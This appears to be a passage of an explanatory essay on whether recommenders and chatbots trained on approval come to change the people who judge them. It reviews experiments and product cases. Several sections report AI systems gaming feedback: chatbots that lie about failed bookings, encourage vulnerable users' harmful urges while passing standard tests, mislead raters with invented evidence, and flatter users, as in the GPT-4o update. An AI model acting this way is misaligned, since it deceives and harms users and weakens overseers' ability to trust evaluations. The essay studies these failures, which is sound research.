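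Budak and colleagues rightly limit their claim to typical users, because the average effect can be small even when a few people change a lot. Suppose one person in a hundred uses a system so heavily that it pushes them 1 point a week, and has so little other company that k is 0.05. Those people settle 20 points away. If everyone else settles at 1 point, the average is still only about 1.2. Heavy users also supply more than their share of the clicks, so a recommender would learn disproportionately from the people it had changed most.

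### What each side has to show

The growth position is right only if the ratio a/k rises with capability. This could happen if more capable systems push judges harder, if people rely on them so much that other influences weaken, or both. Doubling a and halving k, as in the last row of the table, moves the resting point from 1 point to 4. The change in judges must also raise the system's scores, since otherwise selection would not strengthen it.

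A constant pull-back, k, stops the effect of a given system from building up for ever, but it does not stop stronger systems from having larger effects. If k stays at 0.1 while the push, a, doubles with each new generation of systems, the resting point doubles each time too. To rule out growth, sceptics must show that the push levels off as systems improve, or that the pull-back gets stronger to match it. Warnings could help limit the push, and a warning that halves the push also halves the resting point. Growing distrust of AI could help strengthen the pull-back.

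They must also show that the people who pull someone back do not shift themselves. Suppose half of the pull on a woman's views comes from her friends and half from things the system cannot change, such as her own experience. If the system pushes only her, she still settles 1 point from where she started. If it pushes her friends just as hard, they drift with her and stop pulling her back, and the whole group settles 2 points away.

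An experiment that took her alone off the system would miss half of this effect. Her friends would still be 2 points away and would keep her at 1, so the experiment would show a difference of 1 point. Narayanan makes this point more generally about platforms' own tests, which assume that each user behaves independently. A test on a whole town or school could detect the drift that a test on individuals misses, if most of its members' friends lived or studied there too.

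## The case that the training set-up matters more than capability

Defenders of this view accept that more capable systems are better at whatever their training rewards, but they think the training determines whether a system gains anything by changing its evaluators. A more capable system trained on immediate reactions may therefore change people less than a less capable one trained on months of engagement. Research on AI persuasion gives this view some support, since post-training has affected persuasiveness more than scale has.

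Engineers often set the horizon through a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reaction that comes n steps after an action counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0, only the immediate reaction counts, and the training is myopic. With γ at 0.99, a reaction 100 steps later counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reaction 1,000 steps later counts 0.004%. If each step is one short video, someone who watches 200 a day gets through 1,000 in five days, so even this training gives almost no credit for changing a viewer in a way that improves their reactions only after a month.

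### Hidden and revealed incentives

A system may fail to learn a behaviour that would raise its score because its training never shows it that benefit. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score, and revealed if training would teach the system the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

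In the earlier example, a news site could raise its average engagement by driving moderate readers away, so there is an incentive to do so. Myopic training hides this incentive because a more engaged audience raises only later scores. A change to the training could reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not act on it.

The growth position and its sceptics mostly disagree about whether a system will pursue an incentive that its training has revealed. Noise and easier gains can keep a weak system from doing so, and greater capability can overcome these obstacles. The set-up position concerns the earlier step, whether training reveals the incentive at all. By definition, a system will not learn to pursue a hidden incentive, even with unlimited capacity and training. But whether ordinary training methods really hide such incentives is an empirical question, and Krueger and colleagues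 ran experiments to test it.

### Two small tests

The tests are deliberately tiny, so that any learner with access to an incentive would act on it. Each offers an intended way to score well and another that works by making the learner's future task easier.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, and its penalty is the square of each error. The best guess for both in any single round is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average penalty now and removes the other number's penalty next time. This lowers the total penalty if the other number's variance is above 0.25, but a myopic learner, which considers only the current round, should keep guessing zero.

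The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training rewards only the current round's score, so a myopic learner should defect. The researchers want it to defect, because a learner that cooperates is giving up points now to improve its own future situation, much as a recommender might show someone a dull video today to create a habit.

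Ordinary myopic training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed them. This method trains many learners in parallel, compares their scores at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. Each learner's training (the inner loop) stayed myopic, and only the selection among learners (the outer loop) was new.

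Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. A large population is more likely to contain a rare learner that gives up present score for future score, much as the batch of 1,000 outputs in the earlier example was more likely than the batch of 16 to contain a rare, powerful one. Population-based training failed even when it compared learners after every round, because a learner that switches to defecting beats steady cooperators only in the first comparison. It gets 0.5 in its first round of defecting and −0.5 in every later one, while steady cooperators get 0.

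Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the scores that followed it, sometimes failed even with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up mostly cooperating. It tended to repeat itself, so its cooperative rounds mostly followed other cooperative rounds and scored 0, while its defections mostly followed defections and scored −0.5. Its estimates for the two actions were therefore about equal, although defecting scores half a point more in any round. This happened only when the learner started with a cooperative first state and one invented memory of a bad defection. Without these, it always learned to defect.

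Their remedy was to rotate the learners through several copies of the environment, so that when one learner improved its situation, the next to arrive got the benefit. This stopped every Q-learning failure and brought population-based training back to nearly ordinary behaviour in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

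### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the reader clicked on an article. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that type of reader's interest in it, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Every recommender therefore changed its audience. They tested whether population-based training, which here selected for accurate predictions of clicks, would increase that change.

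Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation did not noticeably reduce the drift. The researchers think swapping is unsuited to this simulation because the audiences in the different copies grow apart, so a recommender that fits one may not fit another.

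One result counts against the view that the training set-up matters more. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training when accuracy was low, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. If so, capability matters a good deal once the set-up allows it to. But the simulation is crude. The result held only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did, and the simulated readers could not tire of a topic from seeing too much of it.

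### One recommender, two horizons

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, in which long-horizon training drove users' tastes to a single spot, offers a cleaner comparison. Their myopic and long-horizon recommenders had the same design and learned by the same method. They differed only in the discount factor γ, which was 0 for the myopic recommender and 0.99 for the long-horizon one, so any difference in results came from the set-up, not capability.

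In this simulation, tastes are directions on a circle, and people like an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Users' tastes started near 130°. People with tastes near 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn the most from them.

The researchers defined "safe shifts", changes in taste that a designer is willing to trust, rather than trying to define a good change. They then measured how far each recommender took users away from these shifts. One safe shift is no change at all, and another is the change that would happen under random recommendations. The measure calculates how much a user would have liked the items they chose if their tastes had followed the safe shift. A recommender that converted Bob to conspiracy theories, as in the earlier example, would do badly on this measure.

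They also trained recommenders on a broader objective that weighted engagement and the two safe-shift scores equally. The table shows each recommender's average totals.

| Training by Carroll and colleagues | Liking under the user's actual tastes | Liking under original tastes | Liking under tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
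| Myopic, broader objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Lengthening the recommender's horizon raised engagement by 31%, but it left users with choices that they would originally have valued at about zero. The recommender that kept closest to the safe shifts also had a long horizon. A longer horizon made the recommender better at pursuing whatever its objective contained, so it protected users' original tastes when the objective included them. The signal therefore mattered at least as much as the horizon.

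A company could not calculate these scores directly, because it sees clicks and not tastes. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating them from the company's logs:

1. A model reads the lists of items that a user saw and the choices they made, and estimates the user's current tastes.
2. An assumed rule turns those tastes into the probability of each choice from the next list. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices on record.
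3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, engineers let it produce a list, let the model choose as the user would, add that choice to the history, and repeat.
4. They average many simulated futures.

In the simulation, these estimates ranked the two long-horizon recommenders correctly but overrated the one trained only on engagement, putting its total at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. The method depends on the assumed rule for choices. The researchers also say they arranged the simulation so that long-horizon training would act on its incentive to change tastes, which not every real setting will allow. Their result shows how much the set-up can matter, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect in a real product.

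Letting users signal disinterest can also give them more control. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who spend longest on things they don't especially value. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, but a favourite singer distracts her and holds her attention for 30 minutes, compared with 10 for calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will play the singer unless she rejects the singer more than two times in three. Rejecting the singer means less enjoyment now, so only a listener who looks far enough ahead will do it, and the algorithm steers everyone else. Shirali proves that a small signal of disinterest that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. Her tastes stay fixed, so the model doesn't directly address evaluator-shaping, but it shows that adding a button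 can change whether the user or the algorithm does the steering, even when the algorithm's capability stays the same.

### The outer loop in real companies

Population-based training casts doubt on whether companies can keep the incentive to change people hidden by training myopically, because it is a form of blind selection. Companies run a similar process when they test several versions of a product on users and keep the winner. The inner training may reward only the next click, but the test counts everything a version's users do until it ends, including anything they do because the version has changed them. Each group of users also normally stays with one version, as the learners stayed in one environment before the researchers began to swap them.

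This outer loop is large. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. The companies care about use over quarters or years, so analysts extrapolate. In the workshop's standard example, they use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

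Short tests detect only part of a slow change. According to the participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily use of a social network takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, it reaches 15% of its full size after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. The outer loop therefore has a longer horizon than myopic training, but a short one compared with the years over which tastes can change. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more.

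Measuring results over a longer period doesn't always favour changing people. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that hold back clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube marked down "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group. People shown more poor content probably lost patience with it, a change in evaluators that lowers the score. Judged on activity, Facebook's test would have favoured clickbait after one month but not after two years.

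Sigerson and colleagues regard such reversals as rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for a company that wants quick decisions, but two months is too short to reveal something like Facebook's two-year reversal. Workshop participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Product testing also selects less strongly than population-based training, which can copy the best learners' parameters many times within a single training run. A round of product tests takes days or weeks and compares only the changes someone proposed, and the company also considers costs when deciding what to adopt. Krueger and colleagues' simulations show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but they are therefore poor evidence of how strongly a company's tests do so.

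In principle, a company could use the swapping remedy by moving users between versions every day. If one version changed its users, the other versions would then benefit. But the company could no longer tell which version brings people back month after month, which is what it most wants to know.

### Longer horizons in current products

Many companies no longer rely on the outer loop alone to optimize for outcomes beyond the next click. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally been myopic but that long-horizon training was a growing trend. Several companies have since published details of using such training in live products.

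*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. One recommender optimised the next step, and the other had learned to maximise engagement over a whole session. The session-trained recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Changing the horizon had large effects, but they don't show that anyone's tastes changed. The session-trained recommender was also rewarded only for engagement within a session, so it would get almost no reward for a taste that develops over several weeks.

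*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou trained a recommender on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on the company's short-video feed in late 2024, weekly retention rose by 0.021% and average watch time by 0.131%. The researchers consider a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant on a platform of that size. This objective directly rewards a viewer's growing attachment to a creator, which is close to a lasting change in taste. But the gains could also come from finding creators that viewers would have liked anyway.

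A recommender system at Pinterest shows why it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, wanted people to return to the site, but return visits are infrequent, delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation. They therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a return, and found that the best predictors were saving items and exploring deeply from one item to related ones. When someone opens an item, the system adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same session, giving less weight to later ones, and uses the total as that item's training label. An ordinary model trained to predict these labels will pursue longer-run engagement even though its algorithm does not look ahead, because the labels already include later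 actions.

The method now runs on Pinterest's home feed, related items, search and notifications. The evidence linking deeper sessions to return visits is partly observational, so the people who explore deeply may be those who were going to return anyway. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested an earlier Pinterest system that encouraged people to go back to items they had saved. Over two months, in groups of about 12 million users, the system raised clicks on those items by 0.95% to 1.42%.

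Other products still combine an immediate signal with a longer-run check. Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, uses a language model to suggest searches and retrains it daily on a reward based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the system raised seven-day retention by 3.73% in a 30-day test. Meta's chatbot training on heart emojis also used an immediate signal, rewarding each reply only for its own chance of earning a heart. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the problem of judging long-run effects from short tests may also apply to chatbots, where the changes tested would be to the model or its standing instructions rather than to a ranking algorithm. A small edit that made replies warmer could win such a test because people came back more often in the second week, even if training had never rewarded a reply for anything that happened after it.

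YouTube's system is the hardest case for the view that the training set-up matters more than capability, because AI now helps to design the set-up. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that learns to maximise a cumulative reward, which engineers build from what users do within a session. AI agents based on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to that model, including changes to the reward itself. One agent searches the logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also have higher watch time, and uses them to rewrite the reward. Another ranks the proposals every day and chooses which to test live against YouTube's main business metrics. Several of the resulting changes have gone into the live product.

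This outer loop is only partly blind, since the agents have to explain why each proposed change might work. The loop also lets capability affect the signal and the horizon, as well as the model that learns from them. If long-run rewards have been rare mainly because they are hard to design, more capable agents will make them more common, and the set-up will no longer be an explanation separate from capability. That may take time. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three similar systems and warns that agents free to choose what to try rarely succeed, because every change needs an expensive and noisy trial.

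Engineers can still restrict the search. The instructions for YouTube's agents limit how far certain metrics may move, giving a rise of 1% as an example. Such a limit could restrain evaluator-shaping only if one of the metrics detected changes in users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues tried to build a measure of this kind.

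## What training on human approval has produced in language models

Under all three positions, selection could favor behavior that changes people. Language models are a good place to check what it favors in practice, because researchers can train one on approval and then read what it writes. So far, such training has produced catering and deception, and has come close to evaluator-shaping in only one simulated task.

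### Four tasks with simulated users

The experiment by Williams and colleagues that produced the false booking reports is the most detailed of its kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and repeated this cycle:

1. The model replied to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from the AI company Anthropic, had written their situations in advance, and in most tasks another copy of Llama played the users.
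2. The simulated user rated the reply on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers trained the model on these ratings.
5. The updated model returned to step 1.

The table shows the four kinds of task, which had about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Task | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned | Kind of result |
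|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Described a harmful urge and liked support for it | To encourage the urge | Catering |
| Political questions | Revealed a political opinion and liked agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Catering |
| Booking | Wanted a ticket, disliked hearing of an error and could not see the booking fail | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip | Mostly deception |
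| Action advice | Was unsure about trying something risky, and enjoyed it if they went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead | Closest to shaping |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for approval to sell medicines from her pharmacy and gamble the proceeds. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to hide it. The reply was extremely harmful, but it catered to a wish she already had. The conversation ended after one reply, so training could not have rewarded the model for any later change in her.

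In the booking task, the chatbot mostly deceived users about a single output, but some replies could also change what the user wanted. After a failed booking, the chatbot might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who then drops the trip no longer minds that the booking failed, though the change in what they want is limited to that trip.

Action advice comes closest to evaluator-shaping. Suppose a stressed office worker asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. The chatbot answers, a second model estimates how likely the worker is to try it, and a random draw with that probability decides whether he does. If he tries bingo and enjoys it, he tends to rate the chatbot's next message higher. Because the researchers scored the whole conversation, the first reply also got credit for that later rating. The chatbot therefore learned to raise its score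 by changing what people did.

This falls short of shaping because the conversation ended after two replies, so nobody can tell whether the change would have lasted. The researchers also built in the link between the risky act and the higher rating. They considered calling their results "feedback tampering" but chose "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as a change in a user's preferences or values.

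### Targeting a minority

Most people would not approve of a chatbot that encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran therapy talk again with a mixed population. A small group rewarded encouragement, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The rest had independent characters and rewarded sound advice. Even when the exploitable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

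This weakens the sceptics' point that the average effect is small, because a model that treats 98 users in 100 well can look harmless by any average measure. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety training made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

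The other remedy, which often helped, was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

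Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was artificial. Their booking tool consistently failed, and they made risky actions lead to better ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to play the users in the action-advice setting because Llama wasn't realistic enough. They claim only that the simulated feedback is plausible for some minorities of users, not that it represents users in general. Running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

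### Do real people reward agreement?

The simulated users rewarded agreement because the researchers had told them to. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's own training data to examine whether real people also reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies in which a paid worker had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

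Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether workers picked it. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful replies. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues showed workers a mistaken belief with one reply that corrected it and another that convincingly agreed with it. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the mistake was harder to recognise.

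The workers in that test did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the test measured how often a well-written falsehood fools a neutral judge. It did not measure how often people prefer answers that cater to their own beliefs. Someone who holds the mistaken belief might prefer agreement more often.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question the view that people generally reward flattery. The researchers, most of them at Meta, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it in three datasets. These were one from Anthropic, one from Chatbot Arena (a public site where people vote between two models' replies) and Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries.

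| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 pp |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 pp |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 pp |

The gaps are small and were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the preferred reply was more agreeable by 23.4 pp. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was −2.3 pp. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open site pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment encourages people to think about values. The signal a company gets therefore depends on whom it asks and how, which supports the set-up position.

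### How a weak preference can grow

A small preference in the data may have a large effect on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how optimising for a learned reward changes a model's tendency to endorse false beliefs that its users reveal.

In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal trained model gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If agreeable replies score d points more than others, this would multiply the odds of agreement by e^(d/β).

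Ignoring ties, the Chatbot Arena figures give a d of about ln(28.4/19.8) = 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the starting model agrees with its user 20% of the time, training would raise this to 26% with a strong penalty (β = 1) and to 60% with a weaker one (β = 0.2). The Community Alignment figures give a d of only 0.10, which would raise agreement to 29% with the weaker penalty.

This example assumes that agreeable replies are otherwise no better or worse than other replies. Real rewards also favour accuracy, which conflicts with agreement when the user is wrong. That may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they selected replies using the reward model behind Claude 2. As they picked the best reply from more candidates, up to 32, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. However, some forms of sycophancy increased during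 the full reinforcement learning used to produce Claude 2.

The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings in that stage cannot be the only cause. AI judges may be another cause. Companies increasingly use language models to grade replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

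### Misleading the raters

Models can win approval in ways other than agreeing with people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at passing off wrong answers as right ones. The experiment has been influential because its raters were real people.

In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a computer program. The researchers trained two models on the story task, each with a different reward, and one on the programming task. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.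 Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training by Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward learned from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 pp | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 pp | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
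| Programming | 14.3 pp | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the reward built for the story task, the raters were wrong more often than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those of the untrained models, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained story models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests the students typically ran, even when it was wrong.

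Wen and colleagues describe the raters as becoming worse at evaluating, but the models misled the raters rather than reshaping them. The outputs became more deceptive, and the raters would presumably have judged the old ones as well as before.

The result also has a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories off so early that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Micah Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users, so he was not looking for reasons to dismiss the danger.

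The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two versions of the experiment. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

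According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This reply has some merit, since real raters often can't check what they read. But Wen and colleagues did not mention the missing text in their paper, and they presented the training as standard practice.

The correction also matters to the sceptics' argument about easier gains. Training mostly improved the model's answers when the model could find the right one, but otherwise the only way to score higher was to argue better. In terms of the earlier worked example, cutting the stories left almost no spread in quality, so selection could act on little except differences in persuasiveness. The danger may therefore be greatest on tasks where neither the model nor its judge can easily tell what is right.

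### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

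OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone than flattery. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because users had responded well.

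The release began on 24 April and finished on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

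Training and A/B testing both failed here. Training rewarded replies that users rated highly, and the tests then favoured the version that users preferred. Checking a model with a second measure of approval offers little protection against approval-seeking.

This is the clearest real case of catering that followed from selection for approval, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. Memory may have contributed. OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Later tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it can, since putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

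The episode also provides little evidence about lasting change. The update was live for only a few days, and the quick reaction suggests that many users' standards were intact. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might remove flattery that people soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction doesn't distinguish users the chatbot has served well from users whose standards it has changed. Bob, whom the recommender converted to conspiracy theories, would have reported being very satisfied.

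### Ratings from real conversations

Evidence from Claude's users is more directly relevant to whether AI systems reshape their judges. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this than in conversations overall. This held across subject areas.

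When the distortion had actually happened, users still gave above-average ratings if it had affected their view of reality, but substantially below-average ratings if it had affected their value judgements or actions.

In action advice, by contrast, the simulated users rated the chatbot more highly after acting on its advice. If real users tend to mark a chatbot down after acting on its bad influence, training on their ratings would discourage that kind of influence. False beliefs are more worrying, because users may never discover the mistake and so have no reason to mark the chatbot down. But the higher ratings there might come from people who already held the belief and enjoyed hearing it confirmed. The comparison is between conversations, and doesn't track whether the same people's ratings rose after their beliefs changed.

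Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do great harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought training for engagement could have caused the behaviour in one case. But a handful of cases cannot establish that the training was the cause, particularly since people may use such platforms because they are lonely or in distress.

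### What the training could reward

None of these systems needed to understand why its behaviour worked. In a variant of therapy talk, Williams and colleagues removed the hints about gullibility, so that the users who rewarded encouragement differed from the others only in their favourite colour, which gives no clue as to why encouragement pleases them. The model still learned to encourage harmful urges in people who liked red but not in people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles.

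The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often seemed willing to manipulate people for their supposed good. It rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence for or against the model having a plan.

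Lasting change in the judges is harder to find this way, because almost none of this training could have rewarded it. Wen and colleagues trained their models on judgements of single outputs, and most of the simulated conversations ended after one or two replies. Williams and colleagues tried longer horizons, of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attributed this to their training method and expect better methods to make any manipulation more effective. The growth position predicts the same, but a failed attempt at long-horizon training is not evidence for either side. Ten steps would also cover only one long conversation, whereas a student's tolerance for criticism might take months to change.

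Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to tailor its responses to the person rating them, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about that person. A paid rater usually judges a conversation that someone else had with the model, so the model has no information about the rater and can learn only what works on raters in general.

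## How much recommenders and chatbots have changed people

Training can favour changing people only if something the system does changes them. Simulated users change as much as researchers program them to, so measuring how large the effect is and how long it lasts requires studying real people. Randomised studies are the best guide, because from observation alone researchers cannot tell whether individual users changed or different people started or stopped using the system.

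A change that a system causes in people counts as evaluator-shaping only if it also raises the system's later scores. Researchers have mostly measured people's opinions and have rarely checked whether a change in opinion raises those scores.

### Taking the algorithm away

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. The change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content users saw, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

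This result seems to support the sceptics. The algorithm increased engagement without measurably changing users' political attitudes, as we would expect if it only catered to people. The experiment therefore also gave no evidence of a change in attitudes that would raise Meta's later scores.

But the participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment began. The experiment measured what happens when exposure stops, so it could miss any earlier effect that persisted. Researchers could avoid this problem by controlling what people see from the start.

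### Twenty-three minutes of video

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, they tested 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five in total, including the first. Some participants were always offered two videos from each side of the issue, while others were offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before and straight after viewing, which lasted 23 minutes on average.

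The fourth experiment tested the popular idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. When the researchers analyzed video transcripts, they found that YouTube's recommendations led, on average, from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. To test the idea, the researchers therefore showed people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

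One-sided recommendations barely changed anyone's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), they had a significant effect on only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 3 points to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 5. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect than the constant ones. The method could still detect persuasion, since the choice of opening video shifted moderates' opinions when one-sided recommendations followed it.

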